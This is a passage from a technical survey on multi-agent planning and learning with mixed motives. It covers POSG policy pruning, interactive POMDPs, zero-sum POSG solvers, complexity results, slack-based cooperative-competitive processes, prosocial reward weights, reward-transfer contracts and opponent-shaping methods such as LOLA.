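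In the Battle of the Sexes, A is better if the other agent chooses A, and B is better if the other agent chooses B, so the algorithm can't delete either. When the game is played twice, the algorithm keeps all eight trees for each agent. It then returns 64 joint policies without a basis for choosing among them.

If the agents share a reward, they can then calculate the value of every remaining joint policy and pick the one with the highest value. Deleting trees is safe because at least one optimal joint policy always remains. If an optimal joint policy uses a deleted tree, the agent can switch to that tree's replacement without lowering the team's reward, because the replacement does at least as well whatever the other agents do and all the agents share the same reward.

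With separate rewards, the same deletions can remove an action that another agent cares about. Suppose the row agent gets a reward of 1 from either of its two actions, while the column agent gets 5 from the first and 0 from the second. Since the row agent is indifferent, the algorithm may delete either action, including the one that helps the column agent. With a shared reward, the column agent would be indifferent too, because both agents would get the same reward from each action.

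Deleting a tree only when another is strictly better would protect ties, but working backwards from the end would still remove some equilibria that a direct comparison of complete policies would keep. Suppose a seller threatens to burn the goods if the buyer refuses a price. Game theorists call this an incredible threat, because burning the goods is strictly worse for the seller than keeping them. The algorithm therefore deletes burning as a final step. But a complete policy that includes the threat may not be strictly worse than the alternatives, because the seller never has to burn anything if the buyer accepts.

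Hansen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem with a shared reward. Two radio nodes send messages over a channel that can carry only one at a time, and the team earns 1 for each message that gets through. A method that built every tree ran out of memory after three steps. The algorithm reached four steps with about 1% of the trees that the other method would have needed, and found a joint policy worth 3.89 out of a possible 4. It gained only one step because the number of trees still grows very fast.

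### Planning from one agent's point of view

Someone building a single agent may not need a solution for the whole group. The agent needs to choose its own actions well, given its beliefs about the others. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi developed this approach in 2005 as the interactive POMDP.

In an interactive POMDP, an agent's belief gives a probability to each combination of a physical state and a model of the other agent. A model can be a simple rule, such as tit-for-tat, or a full description of a decision-maker, with its own reward function, observations and belief. Because these models can have different reward functions, an agent can be uncertain about what another agent wants. The driver who sees another car edging into the lane, for example, can give 70% probability to a model in which the other driver hasn't noticed them and 30% to one in which the other driver is pushing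 in.

After each step, the agent updates its belief as follows:

1. It works out what the other agent would have done under each model.
2. It combines the predicted action with its own to predict the new physical state.
3. It considers what the other agent might have observed, and updates the belief inside each model accordingly.
4. It raises the probability of the combinations that fit its own observation and lowers the rest.

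When one agent models another's beliefs, those may include beliefs about the first agent's own beliefs, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut this off at a finite level. A level-0 agent has no model of the other and treats its actions as random noise in the environment. A level-1 agent models the other as level 0, a level-2 agent can model it as level 1, and so on. At each level, the agent effectively faces a POMDP with a larger state space and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. The agent doesn't have to select an equilibrium because its initial belief determines what it expects the other to do.

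Suppose that in the Battle of the Sexes, a level-0 agent thinks the other agent is equally likely to go to either place, and each higher-level agent is certain that the other is one level below it.

| Level | Row agent goes to | Column agent goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |

A level-0 agent goes to its favourite place. A level-1 agent expects this and goes to the other's favourite. If the agents' levels differ by one, they meet at the place the lower-level agent chooses. If both are level 1, each goes to the other's favourite place and they miss each other. If both are level 2, each expects the other to come to its favourite place, so each goes to its own and they miss each other again. Each agent's choice is correct given its belief about the other, but the beliefs can't both be true, because each agent thinks it reasons one level deeper than the other.

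Agents with less certain beliefs can learn from such failures. Suppose the row agent thinks the column agent will insist on B with probability $x$ and otherwise go to A. The row agent expects $2(1-x)$ from going to A and $x$ from going to B, so it goes to A if $x$ is below 2/3. Each time the column agent goes to B, $x$ rises, and eventually the row agent goes to B too. However, the row agent can learn only about models it considered possible at the start. A column agent that understands how the row agent learns also has a reason to insist on B for a while, even if it would otherwise have gone to A.

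Most of the computation goes into solving the models. If an agent considers $M$ models at each level, planning at level $l$ requires solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each of which may be hard to solve. The advantage is that the agent can plan against a partner that is not playing an equilibrium. The 2004 algorithm can't produce a plan for an agent in the Battle of the Sexes, while an interactive POMDP always can, though the quality of the plan depends on the agent's initial belief.

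### Opponents with private information

A game between two agents with opposed rewards has a single value even when the agents have private information, so it is clear what counts as a solution. A shared-reward planner can use the occupancy state, described earlier, to turn a Dec-POMDP into a problem it can solve one step at a time. Since 2022, several papers have extended this approach to zero-sum POSGs.

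*HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main obstacle with Matching Pennies. The row agent places its coin face down, and the column agent then places its own without looking. If the row agent picks a side at random, the column agent gets 0 on average whatever it does. A planner that solved the second step separately could therefore choose "always heads" for the column agent. But the row agent could then switch to heads at the first step and win every time. The column agent's policy is good enough for the occupancy state the planner considered, but not for the whole game. This problem doesn't arise in a Dec-POMDP, because the agent that moves first has no reason to depart from the plan.

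Delage and colleagues proved that the value of the game can still be written as a recursive formula over occupancy states. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value, along with policies that achieve those bounds in the original game. It explores where the bounds are far apart and always brings them within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ in finite time.

Each improvement took a lot of computation because the algorithm had to solve a linear program with potentially one constraint for every rule the opponent could use at that step. If the opponent has two actions and twenty possible histories, there are $2^{20}$ such rules, or about a million. Delage and colleagues made this manageable by including only rules the algorithm had already encountered. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* showed how to make the same improvement with exponentially fewer constraints, and reported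 that the method could then handle larger problems.

Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, argue that the earlier conversions still did not fully preserve the original game. One assumes a central planner who chooses both players' policies, so recovering policies that are safe for each player to use takes extra bookkeeping. Another assumes that both players announce their policies, and a real opponent may easily exploit the policies it produces.

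Their solution gives each player a separate planning problem. A player knows which rules it has chosen but not the opponent's, so it tracks every occupancy state consistent with its own choices. In Matching Pennies, the column agent's set includes every probability with which the row agent might have placed heads. The column agent must do as well as possible against the worst of these, which rules out "always heads" and leads it to randomise equally. The two players' sets share exactly one occupancy state, the true one. Escudie and colleagues prove that the new game has the same values and equilibria as the original. In their tests on standard benchmarks, a planning algorithm based on it matched or outperformed existing methods.

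Counterfactual regret minimisation is an alternative to these planners for solving zero-sum games with hidden information. In this method, a program repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards actions that would have done better. Delage and colleagues point out that programs built on it have beaten top human players at two-player no-limit poker. The advantage of the newer planners is that they can reuse planning methods developed for fully observed games.

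None of this extends easily to mixed motives. The construction by Escudie and colleagues works because each player can safely assume the worst about the other. When interests partly agree, that assumption is wrong, and in the Battle of the Sexes it leaves each agent with an expected reward of 2/3. To do better, a planner has to predict which equilibrium the agents will play from each occupancy state onwards. Different predictions give the same state different values, as in the choice between staying at home and going out. Future behaviour may also have to depend on who deviated earlier, because punishment often keeps agents cooperating. An occupancy state describes what the agents have probably done under their policies, so by itself it is a poor guide to how they should respond when one deviates.

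### How hard it is to find an answer

Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2007 that competition can make the worst case harder than it is for a Dec-POMDP. They considered a POSG with two opposing teams and asked whether one team has a strategy that guarantees it a positive expected reward. This problem is complete for the class $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$. To check a proposed policy for a Dec-POMDP, a computer only has to calculate its value, but here it must also establish that no joint policy of the other team defeats the proposal. This adds a second enormous search to the search for a policy. Most researchers expect $\text{NEXP}^{\text{NP}}$ to be harder than NEXP, although nobody has proved it.

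The added difficulty comes from having teams. Delage and colleagues describe a linear program that exactly solves the game between two single opponents that remember their own histories. Its size grows with the number of histories rather than the much larger number of policies, so exponential time is enough when the horizon is no longer than the problem description. Planning for two teammates with private information is NEXP-complete, so in the worst case it is probably easier to compute how two such agents should compete than how they should cooperate.

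Conflicting interests make the problem difficult even when all the agents can see the state. An MMDP can be solved in polynomial time as a single MDP. A general-sum stochastic game always has an equilibrium in stationary policies, but *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* shows that approximating one to high precision is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game for two agents is already as hard as any problem in the class, so having many states doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder.

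Correlated equilibria avoid this difficulty in one-shot games, but not in general. In 2022, Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang studied coarse correlated equilibria, which are easier to satisfy because each agent has to decide whether to obey the device before hearing its recommendation. They showed that finding even an approximate one in stationary policies, which don't change over time, is PPAD-hard for two agents who take turns. The problem becomes tractable if the policies can also depend on the time step.

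These results are about finding any equilibrium, and finding a good one can be harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a one-shot game for two agents has a Nash equilibrium in which their total payoff reaches a given target. If the two agents share a reward, an algorithm can answer the same question by scanning the payoff table once for its largest entry.

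## Between full cooperation and self-interest: slack, mixed rewards and transfers

Several models include a number that moves the agents gradually between one reward for the whole group and a separate reward for each agent. In some of these models a designer sets the number, while in others the agents accept it themselves, which matters if they have different owners.

### A group reward with slack

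Wray and colleagues designed the cooperative-competitive process (CCP) for agents that have both a common task and private goals, such as a self-driving car that has to cooperate with other vehicles while trying to reach its own destination. A CCP is a POSG with an additional group reward $R_0$, so each joint policy has a group value $V_0^{\pi}$ as well as a value $V_i^{\pi}$ for each agent. The model prioritizes one kind of value over the other, and a number called the slack limits how far the prioritized value may fall below its maximum.

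In the group-dominant version, the group value comes first. If $V_0^*$ is the highest group value that any joint policy achieves and $\delta$ is the slack, the permitted joint policies are

$$\Pi^G = \{\pi : V_0^* - V_0^{\pi} \le \delta\}.$$

A joint policy is a solution if it is permitted and no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy in a way that keeps the joint policy permitted.

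Suppose the group reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the sum of the payoffs, which is 4 if both agents cooperate, 3 if one defects and 2 if both do. If neither agent randomises, the solutions are:

| Slack | Permitted outcomes | Payoffs in the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Mutual cooperation | 2, 2 |
| At least 1 but less than 2 | Everything except mutual defection | 3, 0 or 0, 3 |
| 2 or more | Everything | 1, 1 |

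With a slack of 1, mutual cooperation is no longer a solution, because either agent can gain 1 by defecting. Once one has defected, the other would prefer to defect too, but that would reduce the group's reward by 2.

The individual-dominant version starts with the Nash equilibria for the agents' own rewards. It discards any equilibrium that leaves some agent $i$ more than its slack $\delta_i$ below $V_i^*$, the highest value the agent could get under any joint policy. From the remaining equilibria, it picks the one with the highest group value.

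Wray and colleagues describe the individual slacks as reward that the agents may give up for the group. But the definition still requires an ordinary equilibrium, so no agent gives up anything it could gain by changing only its own strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $V_i^*$ is 3 and the only equilibrium gives each agent 1, so a slack below 2 leaves no solution and a slack of 2 or more leaves only mutual defection. This version is more useful for choosing between equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes, a slack of 1 for each person allows both meeting places, and the group reward can then determine which one is chosen.

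Dec-POMDPs and POSGs are both special cases of the model. It represents a Dec-POMDP when $R_0$ and every $R_i$ equal the shared reward and the group slack is 0. Only optimal joint policies are then permitted, and each is a solution because no agent can do better. The model represents a POSG when it keeps the POSG's individual rewards, uses any $R_0$ and has enough slack to permit every joint policy. The solutions are then the POSG's Nash equilibria. Wray and colleagues suggest a finite-horizon slack equal to the largest group reward times the number of steps, which is enough if group rewards are never negative. Otherwise the slack has to cover the whole range between the largest and smallest rewards.

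### What the slack adds to a POSG

A POSG can give agents any mixture of common and conflicting interests. A CCP adds a limit on what the agents may do together, which changing their rewards can't always reproduce. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times the sum of both payoffs. Defecting then changes its reward by $1-\lambda$, so both agents defect if $\lambda$ is below 1 and neither does if it is above 1. In a CCP with a slack of 1, exactly one of them defects.

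The agents' own rewards give them no reason to respect the limit. With a slack of 0, both cooperate in the model, but each would still gain 1 by defecting, so something outside the model has to stop them. A company that programs every robot in a team can do this, but two companies with one robot each would need some way to hold each other to the limit. An agent also can't tell whether a change is permitted without knowing what the others will do. With a slack of 1, either agent may defect if the other cooperates, but they break the limit if both defect.

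The limit can leave the agents without a solution. Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors, and the group reward is 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. With a slack of 0, they must be certain to choose differently. If one plays rock and the other paper, the first can switch to scissors and win, which the limit permits. The second can then switch to rock, and so on forever. Randomising doesn't help, because at least one agent must still make a definite choice to rule out a match, and the other then does better with the winning reply than with any mixture. The usual equilibrium, in which both choose at random, gives a group value of 2/3, so it becomes available only when the slack reaches 1/3.

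An ordinal potential for the individual rewards removes this problem if each agent has finitely many policies. At the permitted joint policy with the highest potential, no agent can make a permitted change that benefits it. Wray and colleagues prove that their algorithm for the group-dominant version converges in this case. The algorithm gives each agent a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node determines the probability of each action, and the action and the observation that follows determine the probability of each next node. The steps are:

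1. Find controllers for all the agents that make the group value as high as possible.
2. Choose one agent and keep the others' controllers fixed. Find the controller that maximises this agent's own value without lowering the group value by more than the slack.
3. Repeat the second step with other agents until their values stop changing.

The published pseudocode contains a mistake. After each agent's turn, it replaces the original maximum group value with the new, lower one and measures the next agent's slack from there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a slack of 1, the row agent could defect and lower the sum from 4 to 3, and the column agent could then defect and lower it to 2, so the group would lose twice the slack. The algorithm must keep the original maximum to guarantee that the final policy stays within the slack.

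### Who uses up the slack

Wray and colleagues tested the group-dominant version on two problems in which two robots share a grid of four cells and each has a box it can push. At each step, the group reward is 2 if the robots are in the same cell, 1 if they are in neighbouring cells and 0 if they are diagonally opposite. Movement is unreliable, and a robot senses only whether it has bumped into something, with some false alarms. With the discount factor of 0.95, staying together forever would give a total discounted group reward of 40.

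The first problem resembles the Battle of the Sexes, because both robots gain when one pushes its box while the other is nearby, but the one that pushes gains twice as much. In the second problem, the individual rewards are the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, and pushing counts as defection. The tests covered slacks from 0 to 25 and controllers with 2, 4 and 6 nodes, and the results for each combination are averages over 1,000 simulated trials.

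As the slack increased, the group value fell in both problems, while the robots' own values tended to rise in the first and fall in the second. With no slack, the robots met and left their boxes alone, but with a slack of 25, both pushed. Two physical robots running the computed policies behaved the same way. But the robots cooperated at zero slack only because the meeting task kept them away from the boxes. If the group reward had been for pushing boxes, zero slack would have made both defect.

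In both problems, one robot always exploited the other, although they started in symmetric positions. Which one won depended mainly on the order in which the algorithm updated them and on the solver's approximation errors. The one-shot game shows why the order matters. With a slack of 1, whichever agent goes first can defect and use up all the slack. Wray and colleagues leave dividing the slack fairly to future work. An equal division would let each agent defect with probability 0.5, giving each an expected payoff of 1.5, which is worse for both than having no slack.

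Even this small world took a long time to solve:

| Nodes per controller | Battle of the Sexes version | Prisoner's Dilemma version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 47 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 6 | 3 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

### Caring partly about the other agent

A designer can also change what the agents want instead of limiting what they do. Suppose each of two agents gives weight $w$ to the other's reward and $1-w$ to its own:

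$$U_i = (1-w)R_i + w R_j.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects raises its own reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2, whatever the other does. Its mixed reward therefore changes by $(1-w) - 2w = 1 - 3w$. This change is negative when $w$ exceeds 1/3, so cooperating is then each agent's best choice whatever the other does.

The rewards become identical only at $w = 1/2$, where both agents receive half the sum, but the agents can cooperate without fully sharing a reward. At $w = 0.4$, for example, an agent that defects alone gets a mixed reward of 1.8 and leaves the other with 1.2. If only one agent defects, each would rather be the defector, so their interests still conflict, but both prefer the 2 they each get from mutual cooperation.

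The Battle of the Sexes is harder to resolve in this way. Meeting at A gives the row agent $2-w$ and the column agent $1+w$, so when $w$ is below 1/2, each agent prefers the place that gives it the higher original reward. When $w$ is above 1/2, they still disagree, because each prefers the place that gives the other the higher original reward. Partial concern for the other agent can therefore remove the temptation to defect but leave a bargaining problem.

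In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) use a similar mixture to measure how much concern for the group a game requires. They give each agent its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times the sum of everyone's payoffs. The game's selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ for which an outcome with the highest sum is a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets $2 + 4\alpha$ for cooperating and $3 + 3\alpha$ for defecting, so the level is 1. At $\alpha = 1$, each agent counts its own payoff twice and the other's once, which is the same as $w = 1/3$. The Battle of the Sexes has a level of 0 because meeting at either place is already an equilibrium. Matching Pennies has an infinite level because its payoffs always add to zero, so adding a multiple of the sum changes nothing.

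The selfishness level depends on how much an agent gains by leaving the best outcome compared with how much the group loses, so a larger group can make cooperation easier or harder. Suppose an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives 2 to every other agent. The selfishness level is 1 for two agents but only 1/19 for eleven, because each cooperator helps ten others. In a public goods game, agents contribute to a pot that is multiplied and split equally. If the multiplier is 1.5, the level rises from 0.5 for two agents to 1.7 for ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller share.

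For some games with a continuous range of choices, the selfishness level is infinite even though a little concern for others achieves most of the possible gain. Suppose two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. At the output that maximises their joint profit, either firm can gain noticeably by producing slightly more, while the pair loses almost nothing. No weight below 1/2 fully removes this temptation. But joint profit is 0.222 if each firm cares only about itself, 0.245 if $w$ is 1/3 and 0.25 at best, so a weight of 1/3 achieves about 80% of the possible gain. It also raises the price from 0.33 to 0.43, so this is another case of collusion.

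Intermediate weights may also help agents learn. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) notes that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a team reward, which doesn't show who earned it, but that individual rewards create social dilemmas. When the ten delivery robots in the earlier example share a reward, the random variation from the other nine is 1.5 times as large as a robot's own contribution. If each robot instead keeps half its own reward and the rest is split equally among the other nine, that ratio falls to about 0.17. A robot can then learn much faster which of its actions helped, and it still has some reason to help the others.

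### Who would choose to care

The designer of both agents can impose a weight. If the agents have different owners, each owner has to consider whether they would benefit from building an agent that gives weight to the other agent's reward.

In games like the stag hunt, an owner who cares only about their own agent's payoff can gain by making the agent care about its partner's reward. If a hunter cares only about its own reward, it should hunt stag only if it thinks its partner will do so with probability above 3/4. With weight $w$ on the partner's reward, the threshold is $\tfrac{3}{4}(1-w)$, which is 3/8 at $w = 1/2$. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) prove that for two agents, raising either one's weight widens the range of starting beliefs from which both learn to hunt stag. In their experiments with a simple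 two-agent stag hunt, giving just one agent a weight of 1/2 worked almost as well as giving it to both. Prosocial rewards also improved learning in several grid games and an Atari game with a similar structure.

The effect was less reliable with five agents. On a star-shaped network, where four agents each interact only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial could change the outcome for everyone. But even several prosocial agents sometimes made little difference when all agents interacted with one another, or when the result depended on whoever made the least effort. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn against weights above 1/2, because an agent may then accept a loss larger than its partner's gain.

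In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an owner doesn't benefit from having an agent that cares about the other agent. An agent with a weight of 0.4 always cooperates, so when a self-interested partner defects, the partner gets 3 and the first agent's owner gets 0. If both owners choose between a weight of 0.4 and a weight of 0, that choice is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Agreements to share rewards

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, get around this problem by moving rewards between the agents instead of changing what the agents care about. Before they act, the agents sign a binding agreement. Each keeps a share $s$ of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others:

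$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

With two agents, this is the same formula as before, with $w = 1-s$, so the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate if each keeps less than 2/3 of its reward. But now an agent that cares only about its own income has a reason to cooperate, because it receives part of what the other earns. It also has a reason to sign the agreement. If the agreement takes effect only when both sign, each agent gets 2 if both sign and 1 if either refuses.

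Willis and colleagues define the symmetrical self-interest level as the largest share of their rewards that agents can keep while resolving the dilemma. They require cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do, a stricter test than Apt and Schäfer's. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for $n$ agents, when an agent cooperates, the others split the benefit. With the payoffs used here, the level is $2/(n+1)$, so ten agents can each keep at most about 18% of what they earn.

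Agents can often keep more of their own reward if they share only with those who affect them. Suppose ten agents stand in a circle, and each one's cooperation benefits only its neighbour on one side. If everyone has to share equally with everyone else, each agent can keep only 18% of its reward. If each agent instead shares only with the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 2/3, however large the circle is. Willis and colleagues find the best set of transfers with a linear program, which requires that every agent do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the others choose. The number of combinations of the others' choices doubles with each extra agent, and in a test on a laptop the running time rose from 0.02 seconds for 8 agents to 86 seconds for 17.

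Self-interested agents won't always accept such an agreement. In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve can get 1.5 by going straight, so has no reason to sign an agreement under which both swerve and get 1 each. Willis and colleagues conclude that in games like this, any transfer agreement would be irrational to accept under some belief an agent might hold about the other.

Agents may also disagree about the terms of an agreement. Willis and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives one agent 9 and the other 3, while mutual defection gives them 3 and 1. An agreement that makes cooperation the best choice for both can leave each with 6. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the first agent gives up a third of its reward from mutual cooperation and could reasonably ask for better terms. The method finds transfers that lead to the highest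 total reward, whether or not they are fair. It also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to every agent, as a modeller does when adding their rewards.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extend the measure to games too large to solve exactly. They first train agents that keep all their own rewards, then lower the share each agent keeps in stages and continue training. The estimated level is the largest share at which the total reward is not statistically worse than the best total they measured. Starting with selfish agents makes this a hard test, because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits before they can cooperate.

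One of the test environments, Commons Harvest, shows how the dilemma can depend on the number of agents. Agents collect apples, which regrow faster where more apples remain and stop growing once a patch is empty. Groups of two to four selfish agents left enough apples to keep harvesting, but groups of five to seven ate them all and the harvest collapsed. An agent that takes an extra apple keeps the whole benefit, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent in a larger group bears less of that loss.

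In one environment with seven agents, the average total reward was 208 when each agent kept 46% of its reward, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. Keeping less than 29% brought no further improvement. Under a fully shared reward, each agent would keep 1/7, or 14%, so the agents reached the best measured result while keeping about twice that share. These estimates come from five training runs with one learning algorithm. A different algorithm might reach a higher total, or reach its best total at a different share.

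### Contracts that pay for actions

Agents can also agree to payments that depend on what each of them does. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a stage at the start of a stochastic game in which one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. The contract specifies how much reward will move between the agents for every combination of state and actions, and can include a payment for signing. If any agent rejects it, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, they can still choose any action, but the payments are automatic.

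Suppose a contract requires an agent that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma to pay the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| With the contract | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. Both agents accept the contract because they expect 2 with it and 1 without it.

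Voluntary gifts don't have this effect. Once the other agent has cooperated, giving away reward leaves the giver worse off, so it has no reason to keep a promise to give. A contract works because it binds the agents before they act.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can propose any contract and observe the full state, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible maximises the sum of the agents' rewards. The proof relies on payments for signing. The proposer can charge the others an amount that leaves them no better off than if they refused, and so keep the entire gain from cooperation. It therefore does best by making that gain as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row agent can charge the column agent 1 to sign. The row agent then ends up with 3 and the column agent with 1, which is what the column agent would get by refusing.

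The total reward is optimal, but only the proposer benefits. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments to make contracts fairer, though this may lower the total. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because the total is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal. An agent may act to improve what it would get if the next proposal were rejected, even if that lowers the total.

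If the original game has several equilibria, the division of the gains also depends on what the agents expect to happen without a contract. In the asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, meeting at A gives the highest total, 5. Suppose the row agent proposes a contract. If the agents would meet at B without one, the column agent can get 2 by refusing, so the row agent must offer it 2 and keeps 3. If they would meet at A anyway, the column agent gets only 1 and the row agent gets 4. A contract can settle where the agents meet, but they then disagree about transfers instead of which equilibrium to play.

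Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight learning agents in five games. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, an apple harvest, a river that agents must clean before apples will grow, and a road where cars can let an ambulance pass. The ambulance loses 100 for every step of delay and each car loses 1. Without transfers of reward, the cars have no reason to slow down, but the ambulance can still gain after compensating them.

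In almost every case, agents with contracts achieved a higher total reward than agents trained selfishly or agents that could only give gifts. The exception was the two-agent harvest, where apples were plentiful and selfish training did best. In the larger games, standard learning methods sometimes chose poor contracts because the agents hadn't yet learned how to respond to good ones. A two-stage method worked better there. The agents first practised under random contracts, then learned which to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, apart from the two-agent harvest, this method matched or beat a single learner that controlled every agent. That is partly because the single learner has to search a very large set of joint actions, so its score isn't an upper limit on what the agents could achieve.

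The researchers also made the contracts easy to find. In the river game, for example, the agents only had to choose how much to pay for each piece of waste removed, because the researchers had already chosen waste removal as the action to reward. Agents in an unfamiliar situation would have to discover which action to reward.

Both kinds of agreement depend on reliable enforcement. Willis and colleagues mention courts, contracts that execute automatically and programs that can inspect one another before they act. A contract that pays for actions also requires someone to observe who did what, which may be impossible if the agents have private observations. An agreement to share rewards requires only a record of what each agent earned, but it gives the agents a reason to falsify that record. Under the two-agent agreement above, an agent that hides some of its earnings keeps the third of them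 that it should have passed on.

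## Learning with mixed motives: what the experiments found

If nobody can enforce a contract or a reward-sharing agreement, each agent keeps its own reward, and any cooperation has to come from what the agents learn about each other. Agents that learn independently usually learn to defect. Newer methods can teach them to reciprocate cooperation, but these methods still fail in some training runs, and the resulting agents sometimes exploit partners who are too trusting.

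### Dilemmas that take time to play out

In games that run over many steps, researchers can label whole policies as cooperating or defecting, as noted earlier. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, let policies of both kinds play each other and record four average totals. Each agent gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

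- $R$ is greater than both $P$ and $S$.
- $2R$ is greater than $T + S$, so the agents do better by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other.
- Either $T > R$, which makes greed a motive for defecting, or $P > S$, which makes fear a motive. Both can hold.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. The stag hunt has only fear, so this definition is broader than one that requires each agent to gain by defecting. With a shared reward, $T$ equals $S$ and is therefore less than $R$, which rules out greed. Fear is still possible, as in the penalty game.

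Leibo and colleagues tested two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to remove the rival. Each agent learned independently for 40 million steps, using a neural network to estimate the value of its actions. When apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time, the agents learned to fire often. When apples were plentiful, they fired much less often.

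In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey, and the reward for a capture is larger if both wolves are nearby. A larger bonus for joint captures, or a wider area that counts as nearby, led the wolves to hunt together more often.

Both games can produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by which behavior is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity helps with defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. A payoff table doesn't show how hard each choice is to carry out.

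In both of these games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. This was unexpected because, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if agents care enough about the future to fear retaliation. In Gathering, the likely reason is that an attack brings its reward only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. The agents acted on what they could currently see, so they couldn't remember an earlier attack and retaliate, and caring more about the future gave an attacker no added reason to hold back.

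### Why independent learners defect

A simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how learning can destroy cooperation. Suppose the column agent cooperates in each round with probability $y$. The row agent cooperates only if the column agent did so in the previous round, and then with probability $x$. In the long run, the row agent cooperates in a fraction $xy$ of rounds. With the payoffs used here, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2, so the average rewards are

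$$V_1 = 1 - xy + 2y, \qquad V_2 = 1 - y + 2xy.$$

A naive learner uses independent policy gradient, described earlier, and so treats its partner's policy as fixed. For the column agent, the effect of raising $y$ on its reward is $2x - 1$, so it learns to cooperate more if the row agent returns its cooperation more than half the time. For the row agent, the effect of raising $x$ is $-y$. Returning cooperation lowers its reward by 1 each time, and it doesn't account for the column agent cooperating less if it stops, so it lowers $x$. Once $x$ falls below 1/2, the column agent lowers $y$, and both end up defecting for a reward of 1 each.

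The row agent mistakenly ignores how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. Methods that correct this are called opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a potential partner.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

The first such method was LOLA, mentioned earlier, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the adjustable numbers that determine the two agents' policies. A LOLA agent updates $\theta_1$ in three steps:

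1. It predicts its partner's next update. If the partner is a naive learner with step size $\eta$, the update is $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$.
2. It estimates its own value after that update as $V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$.
3. It works out how a change in its own policy would alter the partner's update, and includes this in its own gradient.

With step size $\delta$, the resulting change in $\theta_1$ is

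$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first term is the naive update. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy with how far agent 1 can influence that change.

In the simplified game, the row agent gains $2 - x$ for each unit increase in $y$, and each unit increase in $x$ adds 2 to the column agent's incentive to cooperate. The row agent's gradient is therefore $-y + 2\eta(2-x)$ instead of $-y$. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the gradient is $2 - x - y$, which is never negative because $x$ and $y$ are probabilities. The row agent learns to return cooperation every time, the column agent learns to cooperate, and each gets 2.

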